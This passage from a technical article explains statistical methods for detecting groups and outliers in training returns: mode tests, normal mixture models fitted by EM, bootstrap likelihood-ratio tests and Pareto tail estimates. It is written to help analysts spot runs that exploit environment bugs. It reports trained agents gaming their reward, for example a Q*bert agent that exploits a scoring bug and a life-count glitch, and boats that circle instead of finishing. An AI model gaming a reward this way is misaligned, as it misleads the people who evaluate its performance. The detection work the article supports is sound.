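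| Test | Equal groups, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | Rare group, n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | 12 | 35 | 49 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Silverman, uncorrected | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 37 |
| Hall and York | 17 | 64 | 91 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheng and Hall | 48 | 79 | 93 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues | 27 | 58 | 75 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

The dip test failed on the rare group because, by the $k/(2n)$ rule, 5 percent of the runs can raise the dip to only about 0.025. Hall and York's test found the rare group almost every time, but the researchers gave only that test the interval from 0 to 1, which contained both peaks. It would do less well for someone who had to guess where an unknown exploit might score.

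The figures also qualify Neville and Brownstein's claim that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples. The uncorrected version had far less power on the equal groups. On a third population, with two well-separated groups, it rejected the hypothesis of a single peak in 6 percent of samples of size 100, compared with 95 percent for the dip test. The claim fits Hall and York's corrected version, which had at least as much power as the dip test on all three populations at that sample size.

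Fisher and Marron's test, also included in the study, had high power but is not safe to use. When samples of 50 values came from a one-peaked population with 10 percent of its values drawn from a much wider distribution, the test wrongly found more than one peak 37 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. Returns with a few extreme runs look much like this population.

### A bootstrap dip test for small samples

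Biologists face the same shortage of data. In *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*, Clifton, Braun and Abrams (2018) wanted to know whether features such as beetle horns and deer antlers come in two distinct sizes, but some of their data sets had only 20 animals. They argued that the ordinary dip test is nearly useless at that size, because a small sample from a uniform distribution will usually have a larger dip by chance than a small sample from a typical two-group population.

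The bootstrap dip test uses the same dip statistic as the ordinary test but compares it with different samples. It smooths the data just enough to leave one peak, draws samples of the original size from that curve, and counts how many have a dip at least as large as the observed one. On simulated data with two known groups, it reached significance at smaller sample sizes than the ordinary test.

The gain on real data was modest. In 24 comparisons, the bootstrap p-value was never higher than the ordinary one and was often much lower. The p-value fell from 0.19 to 0.053 for the plumage colour of 62 yellow-breasted chats, a songbird, and from 0.20 to 0.078 for the stripe length of 63 great tits. But the two tests gave the same result at the 5 percent level in every case, and they rejected a single peak only in data sets with more than 100 animals. For the 20 barn owls, the p-value fell from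 0.65 to 0.39, which still doesn't show whether there is one peak or more.

The method also draws its samples from the plain smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth, without the correction to the peak's curvature that Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found necessary. Its rate of false alarms is therefore not guaranteed, even in large samples. Clifton and colleagues tested its sensitivity on simulated data with two groups, but it is harder for a user to know how often the method rejects a single peak when there is only one group.

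### Tied and rounded scores

All these tests assume that scores vary continuously, so that two runs almost never get exactly the same score. Returns often break this assumption. A success rate over 20 episodes has only 21 possible values, and many games award points in steps of 100.

Ties inflate the dip. If $m$ runs share a score, the staircase jumps by $m/n$ there, and a one-peaked curve can match such a jump only at its peak. At any other tied score, the error is at least $m/(2n)$. Suppose 100 boats each enter three races, and we record only how many each boat wins: 10 boats win none, 35 win one, 40 win two and 15 win three. The bar chart has a single peak at two wins, but the second-largest tie makes the dip at least $35/200 = 0.175$, and the test rejects a single peak with a p-value below 0.01. In an extreme case from Maechler's manual, four values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give a p-value of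 0, so even four runs that each pass or fail a single test could give a "significant" result.

The best remedy for tied scores is to record them without rounding and average them over more episodes. If ties remain, the analyst can add random noise to each score, spread evenly over the width of one rounding step. The noisy scores follow the shape of the rounded scores' bar chart, so a chart with one peak stays one-peaked. Since the p-value varies with the noise, the analyst should repeat the test with perhaps 100 sets of noise and report the range of p-values. The noise doesn't restore the detail lost to rounding, so two strategies whose scores round to the same value stay merged.

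Some ties are informative. If 40 of 100 runs score exactly 5,000 and the others are spread around 1,000, a test adds no information beyond that count, and the analyst should find out what produces a score of exactly 5,000. It may be a bug, or 5,000 may just be the highest score the game allows.

### Many environments at once

Researchers often train the same algorithm in dozens of environments. If the returns have only one peak in each of 50 environments, a test with a false alarm rate of exactly 5 percent will wrongly find more than one peak in an average of 2.5 environments, and the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92 percent. If the report mentions only the environment that stood out, readers cannot tell that it was the most extreme of 50.

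The simplest correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so each environment needs a p-value below 0.001. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all rejections. The usual procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. It then takes the largest p-value that is below its own limit and rejects the hypothesis of a single peak for that environment and all those with smaller p-values. This suits an analyst who wants a list of environments to inspect and can accept that a few will be ordinary.

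Both corrections need precise p-values. A bootstrap with 500 artificial samples cannot distinguish 0.001 from 0.002, so a search across 50 environments needs at least several thousand samples for each.

### Why ten runs settle so little

A p-value of 0.4 from a test on ten runs is little evidence that the runs all found the same strategy, because the test would probably have given a similar result if they hadn't.

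If each run has a 0.1 probability of finding an exploit that scores far above everything else, ten runs will include no exploiting run with probability 0.35 and exactly one with probability 0.39. In both cases the dip test can reject only through a false alarm, because a lone run adds nothing to the dip. The probability of at least two exploiting runs is only 0.26, so the test has little chance of finding the exploit even when the scores are perfectly separated. Real groups are less clearly separated, and in the simulations above the dip test found two groups of equal weight only 12 percent of the time in the smallest samples, which had 50 values.

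With ten runs, a significant result is more informative than a non-significant one, especially if it comes from the dip test, provided that the scores aren't rounded and the analyst chose the test in advance. A report should describe a non-significant result as "ten runs could not show whether the returns have more than one peak" and include the dot plot.

### Choosing a test

The test by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues is the best default when there are at least 50 runs and no firm limits on the possible returns. Its false-alarm rate stays near the stated level for a wide range of distribution shapes, and it needs no interval. Cheng and Hall's version detected a second peak more often when the groups were similar in size, so it is a reasonable alternative if the returns are roughly symmetric.

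Hall and York's test is the better choice for detecting a small group of exploiting runs if the environment's rules fix the lowest and highest possible returns and the analyst recorded that interval before training. Silverman's original test has no advantage over it for deciding whether the scores have one peak or more than one.

The dip test rarely rejects a one-peaked population, so it suits an analyst who must convince a sceptic. It is quick, available in standard software and has no settings to adjust. For fewer than 50 runs it is the safest of these tests, and the bootstrap version can be used as an exploratory second check. An analyst who relies on either with 20 or 30 runs should first simulate data with the expected group sizes and see how often the test detects the groups.

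The bimodality coefficient is useful at most for sorting thousands of environments for a first look, and only alongside a plot, because it flags skewed returns and lone outliers as readily as real groups. None of these methods is suitable for a single run far above the rest. The dip test does not detect such a run, while the coefficient and the uncorrected critical bandwidth are sensitive to it but don't show whether it belongs to a second group.

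## Fitting a mixture model and assigning runs to groups

A mixture model can estimate how many runs belong to a second group and which ones they are, if the analyst assumes a shape for the scores within each group. A mode test can show only that returns have more than one peak, and it misses a group that is too small or too close to the others to form its own peak.

*An Overview of Mixture Models* (Young, 2008) traces the method to an 1894 article by Pearson and mentions a use much like this one. Researchers had only young children's performance on a cognitive task and wanted to infer which strategies the children used, so they fitted a mixture with one component for each strategy.

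### Two normal components

The usual choice for each group is a normal distribution. Its density at a score $x$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, is

$$\varphi(x;\mu,\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The two-component mixture is then

$$f(x) = (1-p)\,\varphi(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + p\,\varphi(x;\mu_2,\sigma_2)$$

The model has five unknowns: two means, two standard deviations and the weight $p$ of the upper component. $p$ equals the exploit rate only if the upper component consists of exactly the runs that use an exploit.

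Once the five numbers are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run with return $r$ came from the upper component:

$$P(\text{upper}\mid r) = \frac{p\,\varphi(r;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}{(1-p)\,\varphi(r;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + p\,\varphi(r;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}$$

Suppose 90 percent of runs in some game score around 100 and 10 percent score around 130, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A run at 120 lies two standard deviations above the lower mean and one below the upper mean. The factor in front of the exponential is the same for both groups and cancels, so

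$$P(\text{upper}\mid 120) = \frac{0.1\,e^{-0.5}}{0.9\,e^{-2} + 0.1\,e^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.061}{0.122 + 0.061} \approx 0.33$$

The score is closer to 130 than to 100, but the run is still more likely to belong to the lower group because that group is nine times as large. A run at 130 has a probability of about 0.91 of belonging to the higher group.

A run that scores 122.3 is equally likely to belong to either group. If an analyst splits 100 runs at that score, on average about eight of the ten upper runs and one of the 90 lower runs will fall above it. Averaging the membership probabilities over all runs estimates $p$ better than counting the runs above the cut, because the average accounts for uncertainty about which group each run belongs to.

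A membership probability also depends on the model being right. If there are two normal groups with these parameters, a run at 130 has a 0.91 probability of belonging to the upper one. This is different from the probability that the run used an exploit.

### Finding the parameters by expectation-maximisation

The analyst wants the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. These maximise the likelihood, which is the product of the density $f$ at every run's score. Programs work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. No simple formula gives these parameters, because nobody knows which run belongs to which component. If the memberships were known, each component's mean and standard deviation could be computed directly from its runs. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the parameters, uses the formula above to estimate the memberships, re-estimates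 the parameters from those memberships, and repeats these two steps.

1. Choose starting values for the five parameters.
2. In the expectation step, compute each run's probability $w_i$ of belonging to the upper component.
3. In the maximisation step, re-estimate the parameters, counting each run as a fraction $w_i$ of an upper run and $1-w_i$ of a lower one. For the upper component,

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i, \qquad \mu_2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \sigma_2^2 = \frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu_2)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

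The lower component's mean and variance use $1-w_i$ in place of $w_i$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood rises by less than a tiny amount chosen in advance.

The ten boats show how this works from a poor starting guess. The two components start with means of 1,000 and 1,100, standard deviations of 50 and equal weights. The three circling boats then get upper-group probabilities above 0.99, while the best finisher, at 1,021, gets 0.24 and the worst, at 978, gets 0.05. The first maximisation step moves the upper mean only to 1,159, because the seven finishers still count a little towards it. With the new parameters, the finishers' probabilities shrink, and the upper mean moves to 1,189, then 1,202, and settles at 1,203. In the final fit, the lower group has a mean of 998 and a standard deviation of 14, and the upper group has a standard deviation of 11 and a weight of 0.3.

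A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can get stuck in a local optimum. If both components start with the same mean and standard deviation, they never separate, because every run gets the same membership probability and both means become the overall mean.

Young therefore strongly recommends starting from many different initial values. The analyst runs EM from perhaps 50 random starts, discards any fit in which a component has collapsed, as described below, and keeps the remaining fit with the highest likelihood. A few starts should place the upper component on the highest two or three runs, because random starts often divide the runs roughly in half, and EM may then settle on a split of the main group and miss a rare exploit.

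### A second component without a second peak

Two normal groups of equal size and spread form two peaks if their means are more than two standard deviations apart and one peak otherwise, as Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017) state in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*. This is because a normal curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them is within one standard deviation of both, so both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a peak. If the means are further apart, both curves bend upwards at the halfway point and their sum has a valley there.

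When one group is smaller, it has to be further away. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The Topography of Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, note that weights near 0 or 1 tend to suppress the extra peak. For equal standard deviations, the smallest share that still produces a second peak follows from setting the slope of the mixture to zero. With the means $d$ standard deviations apart, where $d$ is greater than 2, it is

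$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d-x}{x}\,e^{\,dx - d^2/2}}, \qquad x = \frac{d+\sqrt{d^2-4}}{2}$$

| Distance between the means | Smallest share that forms its own peak |
|---|---|
| 2.5 standard deviations | 38% |
| 3 standard deviations | 19% |
| 3.5 standard deviations | 6% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.3% |

In the game with means of 100 and 130, the groups are three standard deviations apart and the upper one contains 10 percent of the runs, so the mixture has a single peak, near 100. Scores near 130 are eleven times as common as they would be without the upper group, but the curve still falls continuously above the peak, and the upper group forms only a shoulder. With the same 10 percent share, a second peak appears once the means are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, so the upper group would have its own peak if its mean were 140, four standard deviations away.

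A mode test cannot detect the upper group in this game even with a million runs, because the population distribution has only one peak. A mixture model can, but only by assuming that each group is normally distributed. Without that assumption, as Ray and Lindsay point out, a single non-normal group could also explain the returns.

The number of peaks can also exceed the number of groups if the analyst fits two measures at once, such as the return and the episode length. Two normal components produce at most two peaks when there is a single measure, but Ray and Lindsay show that they can produce three when there are two measures.

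### One component or two

EM finds two components in any data if the analyst asks for two. To judge whether the second is needed, the analyst fits a single normal distribution as well and compares the two log-likelihoods, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, in the likelihood-ratio statistic:

$$LR = 2(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$$

The likelihood-ratio statistic is never negative if the program has found the best fit, since a mixture with $p=0$ is a single normal distribution. In many other problems, statisticians compare such a statistic with a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of extra parameters. This assumes each extra parameter has a definite true value inside its permitted range.

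*Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018), a genetics paper, explains why both parts of the assumption fail here. If there is only one group, the true weight of the second component is 0, which is at the edge of the allowed range. A component with zero weight can have any mean without changing the distribution, so its mean has no true value. In practice, the program can try the second component everywhere along the axis and keep the position where a chance cluster of scores improves the fit most.

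*On Bootstrapping the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic for the Number of Components* (McLachlan, 1987) uses a parametric bootstrap to estimate how large that statistic becomes by chance. The bootstrap draws simulated samples from a fitted model.

1. Fit one normal distribution and the two-component mixture to the $n$ returns, and compute $LR_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw $n$ artificial returns from the fitted single normal distribution.
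3. Fit both models to the artificial returns and compute their statistic, $LR^*$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times.

The p-value formula in mclust documentation's *mclustBootstrapLRT*, the help page for a function in a widely used R package, is

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \#\{LR^* \ge LR_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where # stands for "the number of". With 999 artificial samples the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Young's overview prints the inequality the wrong way round, so an analyst who copied it would get a p-value near 1 for the strongest evidence. The artificial samples need the same number of EM starts and the same limits on the parameters as the real data. If only the real data get 50 starts, their statistic will tend to be larger for that reason alone.

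As with peaks, the analyst can then test two components against three, and so on. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) objects that the bootstrap is biased because the artificial samples come from parameters estimated from the same data. This is a concern when testing two components against three, but it does no harm when testing one normal component against two, as long as any limits on the standard deviations are relative to each other. Shifting or stretching all the scores then leaves $LR$ unchanged, so its chance distribution doesn't depend on the mean and standard deviation of the single normal group. *Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) proves that, in this case, the bootstrap's critical values converge to the correct ones as the sample and the number of simulations grow.

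The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is faster because it needs no simulation. It subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for each of the model's $k$ parameters:

$$BIC = \ell - \frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

Young uses this form of BIC, in which the better model has the higher value, but some programs reverse the sign. One normal distribution has two parameters, a two-component mixture with a shared standard deviation has four, and one with separate standard deviations has five. The two-component mixture therefore has the higher BIC if $LR$ exceeds $2\ln n$ with a shared standard deviation or $3\ln n$ with separate ones. For the ten boats, with a shared standard deviation, $LR$ is 27.8, well above the required 4.6.

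BIC gives little protection against this error in small samples. With fewer than 20 runs, its threshold for two extra parameters is lower than even the 5.99 required by the ordinary chi-squared rule at the 5 percent level. Young recommends using criteria like BIC only to support another method, such as the bootstrap.

### Why a mixture test and a mode test can disagree

Astronomers have applied both kinds of test to the same data. The Milky Way's globular clusters, which are dense balls of old stars, seem to fall into two groups by their content of heavy elements such as iron. Muratov and Gnedin (2010), in *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters*, fitted a two-component mixture to 148 of these clusters. About 70 percent fell in the metal-poor group and 30 percent in the metal-rich one, with means about 3.4 standard deviations apart. The likelihood-ratio statistic was 27.5,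 and none of 1,000 bootstrap samples from a single normal distribution reached it, so the test rejected one component at the 99.9 percent level. The dip test rejected a single peak at only the 90 percent level.

The two results are compatible because the null hypotheses differ. The bootstrap estimates how often a normal distribution would produce such data. The dip test's null hypothesis includes every distribution with one peak, and its threshold is calculated from the uniform distribution. The clusters clearly don't follow a single normal distribution, but they could still follow some other distribution with one peak. Muratov and Gnedin write that mixture fitting is "more a test of Gaussianity than of unimodality" (Gaussian means normal).

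They also tried the method on 150 values drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. EM returned two components, with means of −0.48 and −0.03, but the likelihood-ratio statistic was only 0.26 and the bootstrap p-value was 0.96. Assigning runs to groups is therefore not evidence that the groups exist unless a test shows that the second component is needed.

Astronomers accepted the two groups of clusters partly because they differ in other ways too. In the three disc galaxies studied in detail, for example, the metal-rich clusters rotate around the galaxy much as the disc stars do, while the metal-poor ones show little rotation. Most theories gave each group its own way of forming. In Muratov and Gnedin's model, however, all clusters form in the same way, during mergers of gas-rich galaxies, and both groups still appear because a few late mergers of massive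 galaxies add many metal-rich clusters. So even strong evidence for a second component doesn't establish that a second mechanism produced it.

### Components that collapse onto a few runs

If the two components have separate standard deviations, the likelihood has no upper limit. When the upper component is centred exactly on the boat that scored 1,215, each tenfold reduction in its standard deviation makes the density at that score ten times higher, which adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood and 4.6 to $LR$. The other component still covers the remaining nine boats, so nothing offsets the gain. The program may then report an enormous statistic and a group that consists of one run.

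The simplest remedy is to make both components share one standard deviation. If one component then shrank onto a single run, the other would shrink too, making the remaining scores extremely improbable. This works for the boats, whose two groups have similar spreads, but it can distort the fit if exploiting runs all score nearly the same and ordinary runs vary widely.

A limit on the ratio of the standard deviations is less strict. Muratov and Gnedin mention Lo's proposal that the smaller should be at least a quarter of the larger. Such limits affect the test as well as the fit. *Likelihood ratio tests of the number of components in a normal mixture* examines a version of the test that allows unequal variances and discusses how the choice of limit affects the speed at which the statistic approaches its large-sample distribution.

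With final returns, the evaluation noise also sets a floor for each component's standard deviation, because we can't expect the scores in a group to vary less than that noise. For the boats, the noise is 10 points with 100 evaluation episodes per run, so no component should have a standard deviation below 10. If circling boats score more steadily than finishers, the floor should be the noise in the circling boats' scores.

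Separate standard deviations can also place very low-scoring runs in the upper group, even when neither group collapses. Suppose the lower group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and the upper group has a mean of 130, a standard deviation of 20 and a tenth of the runs. A run that scores 70 is six standard deviations below the lower mean but only three below the upper one, so the formula gives it a probability above 0.999 of belonging to the upper group. This cannot happen with a shared standard deviation, because the probability of belonging to the upper group then always rises with the score.

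A likelihood-ratio test can help decide between shared and separate standard deviations, but again the usual chi-squared rule is unreliable. According to *A likelihood ratio test of a homoscedastic normal mixture*, the rule was reasonable in simulations only with at least 2,000 observations and well-separated components. Very few analysts have that many training runs. A shared standard deviation is the safer default, and the analyst can refit with separate standard deviations to see whether any run changes group.

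Tied scores make it more likely that a component will collapse onto a single value. If 12 of 40 runs score exactly 5,000, the log-likelihood rises by about 2.3 for each of those 12 runs every time the standard deviation of a component centered there shrinks tenfold. The bootstrap doesn't detect this problem. Its simulated scores come from a continuous distribution and contain no ties, so the observed statistic will probably exceed all the simulated ones. A floor on the standard deviation limits the gain, but if many runs share one exact score, it is better to report their count separately and fit the mixture only to the other runs.

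### Skewed and heavy-tailed scores

When a single group of scores has a long tail on one side, the program can fit two normal components to it, one covering the bulk of the scores and the other covering the tail. The second component will be significant in the bootstrap test, because the bootstrap's artificial samples come from a symmetric normal distribution and rarely have such a tail.

More runs make this error more likely. Suppose the second component improves the log-likelihood by an average of 0.05 per run only because it fits the tail better. With 100 runs, $LR$ is about 10. This is below the 13.8 that BIC requires when the components have separate standard deviations, so BIC selects one component. With 1,000 runs, $LR$ is about 100 and BIC requires only 20.7, so it selects two. In preliminary simulations for *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait*, the parametric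 bootstrap had more power than a method that shuffles the observations, but it was more sensitive to a wrong choice of distribution. Shuffling doesn't help with a plain list of final returns, because the list contains the same scores in any order.

The remedy is to let a single component be skewed. *Bootstrap Likelihood Ratio Test for Finite Mixture Models*, in the mixR documentation, describes an R function that runs the same bootstrap with gamma, lognormal or Weibull components. All three fit only positive scores, and the gamma and lognormal distributions always have their longer tail on the right. If the longer tail is on the left, as when most runs score close to a maximum, the analyst can fit each run's distance below the maximum instead.

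Testing one gamma component against two shows whether a second group is still needed to fit the scores when a single component can be skewed. If it isn't, we can't tell from the scores whether there is a second group or just one group with a long tail. In the game with means of 100 and 130, where the upper group forms only a shoulder, a single skewed component may fit almost as well as two normal ones, and a report should then give both fits.

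To account for heavy tails on both sides, Muratov and Gnedin's program also fits two normal components with the same mean but different standard deviations, which together describe a single peak with unusually many extreme scores. If this model fits about as well as one with two different means, there is little reason to infer a higher-scoring group.

If a loophole is known, the analyst can also measure the shape of a single group's score distribution by closing the loophole and repeating the training with perhaps 50 seeds. None of these runs will have used that exploit. If their scores are skewed too, normal components are the wrong choice for the original runs.

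### Scores bounded at 0 or 1

Many returns are success rates, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a normal component extends beyond these limits. With a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it puts 16 percent of its probability above 1. Real scores with that mean and spread would cluster just below 1 with a tail of lower scores, and a normal mixture would probably need a second component to fit the tail.

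The beta distribution is a better choice because it exists only between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$$

and the two parameters $a$ and $b$ set its mean and spread. When both are below 1 the density is U-shaped, with its highest values at the two ends. A single beta component could then describe a set in which half the runs almost always fail and half almost always succeed, and the test would miss the clearest possible case of two groups. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be greater than 1 prevents this, since each component then has one peak inside the range.

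With that restriction, the density is zero at exactly 0 and exactly 1, so a single perfect run would make the whole likelihood zero. Moving such runs slightly inwards, for example to 0.999, avoids this, but the result may depend on how far they are moved.

If the score is a number of successes in $N$ episodes, a beta-binomial component avoids the problem. It assumes that each run has its own true success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the recorded success rate varies around it by chance. Scores of 0 and $N$ then have positive probability. Ties are also to be expected under this model, since two runs with slightly different policies can easily both succeed in 17 of 20 episodes.

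## One run far above the rest

The dip test doesn't account for how far a lone run lies from the rest, and a mixture component centred on that run can narrow until the fit looks perfect. The analyst instead has to judge whether ordinary training luck could have produced the extreme score. That depends on how often ordinary runs score very high, and a handful of runs provides almost no evidence of this frequency.

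### Three runs on Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changes each cube's colour by landing on it, and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) trained neural networks to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the current network with small random changes to the weights and lets each copy play one game. It then moves the network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies. The researchers did three training runs, each on 400 processors for ten hours, and had each final network play 30 games with slightly different starts.

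| Run | Mean score | Standard deviation between games |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 263,242 | 433,050 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 6 |
| Lowest | 5,137 | 4,094 |

One of the networks they watched had found a bug. The network completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms blink, the game doesn't move on to the second level, and the score climbs to nearly a million before time runs out. The trick often fails, and 22 of the 30 evaluation games ended with a low score. The highest run's figures fit this description, since eight games at about 970,000 points and 22 at a few thousand would give roughly the same mean and standard deviation.

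The number of evaluation games matters a lot for such a run. A single game would have had a 73 percent chance of missing the bug, and the median of all 30 games would have been one of the low scores. Even the mean of the 30 games has a standard error of about 79,000 points.

The researchers also saw a second unusual strategy. The network collects some points, stops trying to complete the level, and lures an enemy to the edge of the pyramid. It then jumps off, and the enemy follows. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network loses a life but earns enough points for killing the enemy to gain a new one, so the cycle can repeat. Lehman and colleagues instead describe it as a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life. Neither group says which run used this strategy, so we cannot match it to a score in the table.

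None of the three scores stood out earlier in training. At a checkpoint at most a fifth of the way through, they were 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850.

### How far ahead the best run can be by luck

The highest mean is 15.8 times the second highest. To judge that factor, we need a model of how quickly high scores become rare. A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a score above $x$ is

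$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{h}{x}\right)^a \quad \text{for } x \ge h$$

Here $h$ is the lowest possible score and $a$ is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling the score halves the share of runs that exceed it when $a = 1$, and cuts that share to a quarter when $a = 2$.

Suppose the second-highest run scored $y$. All we know about the best run is that it scored more than $y$, so the probability that it scored more than $t$ times $y$ is

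$$P(X > ty \mid X > y) = \frac{(h/ty)^a}{(h/y)^a} = t^{-a}$$

Both $y$ and $h$ cancel, and the number of runs does not appear in the result. More runs tend to raise the highest and second-highest scores together, so the ratio between them keeps the same distribution. If boats' scores are instead normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 leads the second best by only about 5 points on average.

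For the Q\*bert factor, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Tail index $a$ | Probability of a factor of at least 15.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.03% |

An analyst who believes the index is 2 would call the run extraordinary, while one who believes it is 0.5 would expect such a lead in one out of four sets of runs.

### Outlier tests

Standard outlier tests avoid this question by assuming a shape. Grubbs' test divides the largest distance from the mean by the standard deviation $s$, a formula given in Social Science Statistics' *Grubbs Test for Outliers*:

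$$G = \frac{\max|x_i - \bar x|}{s}$$

Grubbs' test tests the hypothesis that there are no outliers against the hypothesis that there is exactly one. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, restricts Grubbs' test to approximately normal data. It warns that if the data aren't normal, a significant result may reflect the shape of their distribution rather than an outlier. Bruno and Svoronos (2012) note in *Detection of outliers in measurements* that the Q test also assumes normality.

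For three scores, $G$ cannot exceed 1.1547, however high the top score is. The Q\*bert runs give 1.1538. The p-value is 0.04 if the analyst decided beforehand to look only for a high outlier, and 0.08 if a low one would also have counted. With three scores, $G$ depends only on how the gap between the top two compares with the gap between the bottom two, so three boats that scored 1,000, 1,001 and 1,022 would give practically the same $G$. Dixon's ratio depends on the same comparison and gives the same p-values.

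The result changes if we assume that the logarithms of the scores are normal. Grubbs' test on the logarithms gives a p-value of 0.28.

Pisarenko and Sornette (2011) give a Pareto version of the test in *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions*. They designed it to detect dragon-kings, their term for extreme events with a separate cause. The logarithms of Pareto scores have an exponential distribution, so the gap between the logarithms of the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest scores averages $1/(ak)$, where $a$ is the unknown Pareto index. Multiplying each gap by $k$ puts them all on one scale. The test then divides the top gap by the average of the other rescaled gaps. Because $a$ cancels in this ratio, the test doesn't require an estimate of it.

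The three Q\*bert scores have two gaps. The upper one is $\ln 15.8 = 2.76$, and the lower one, multiplied by 2, is 2.35. The ratio $T$ is 1.17, and with only two gaps the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+T} = 0.46$$

To reach 0.05 with the same two lower scores, the best run would have to score more than $10^{19}$ times as much as the second.

| Assumed shape | p-value for the highest Q\*bert run |
|---|---|
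| Normal | 0.04 |
| Normal after taking logarithms | 0.28 |
| Pareto with unknown index | 0.46 |

Three runs are too few to choose between these rows. Pisarenko and Sornette suggest using 20 to 30 observations. When they compared London's lead over other British cities with the next two, three or four gaps in the ranking, the p-value stayed above their limit of 0.10, and it fell below that limit once they included five or more.

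Even with 15 to 50 observations, a test often misses a single outlier. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, planted one outlier in each simulated sample and tested at the 10 percent level. In samples of 15, the outlier was about 55 times the lower limit $h$ when converted to a Pareto score with an index of 1, and their preferred test detected it in 30 percent of the samples. In samples of 50, the outlier was about 1,100 times the limit, and the test detected it in 64 percent.

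In other simulations, 30 values came from a distribution with a heavier tail than the tests assumed, with no outliers. The tests raised false alarms in 30 to 50 percent of these samples instead of 10 percent. A separate test of the distribution's shape missed the difference about half the time. Checking the shape first is sensible, but with only 30 runs, passing the check gives little protection against false alarms.

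### Estimating the tail index

With enough runs, the analyst can estimate the tail index directly. The Hill estimator uses the $k$ highest scores and compares each with the next one down, $x_{(k+1)}$:

$$\hat a = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}\right)^{-1}$$

If the top scores are typically far above the threshold, the average logarithm is large and the estimated index is small. For the three Q\*bert runs with $k = 2$, the estimate is 0.39. At that index, a factor of 15.8 has a probability of 34 percent, so the lead looks ordinary. But the suspicious run supplied most of the average, so it is being judged by a standard it largely set, and excluding it would leave only two scores.

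*Linear Regression for Power Law Distribution Fitting* (2023) reports that for exact Pareto data, the variance of the estimated index $a$ is about $a^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of observations. The relative standard error is therefore about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 20 percent for $k = 25$. If 25 top scores give an index of 1.5, the range within two standard errors is 0.9 to 2.1. Across that range, the probability of a factor of 15.8 or more falls from 8 percent to 0.3 percent.

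Those 25 scores must all come from the tail. Real returns follow a Pareto shape only at the top, if at all, so $k$ has to be a small part of the total. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) describes a trade-off in which a small $k$ makes the estimate vary a lot and a large $k$ tends to bias it by including scores from the main body. If the tail is the top tenth, $k = 25$ requires 250 runs, which would take a million processor-hours on the Q\*bert setup.

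*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) gives about 50 observations as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate. With fewer, other shapes are hard to rule out even if the data are Pareto, and data from another distribution can appear to fit a Pareto well.

The estimate can also be wrong in large samples. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* applied the estimator to 10,000 simulated values from a heavy-tailed distribution with a true index of 1.8. Analysts usually look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate is stable. Here that range was 200 to 400, which gave an estimate of about 2.85. The estimate was close to 1.8 only for $k$ below 50.

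Overestimating the tail index makes a lucky run look like an exploit. A factor of 15.8 has a probability of 0.7 percent with an index of 1.8 but only 0.04 percent with an index of 2.85. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, study the same problem in flood protection, where an index that is too high makes disasters seem too unlikely. They multiply the Hill estimate by a number below 1, which adds some bias but makes overestimating much less likely. An analyst who wants to avoid false accusations can do the same.

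### When two or three runs stand apart

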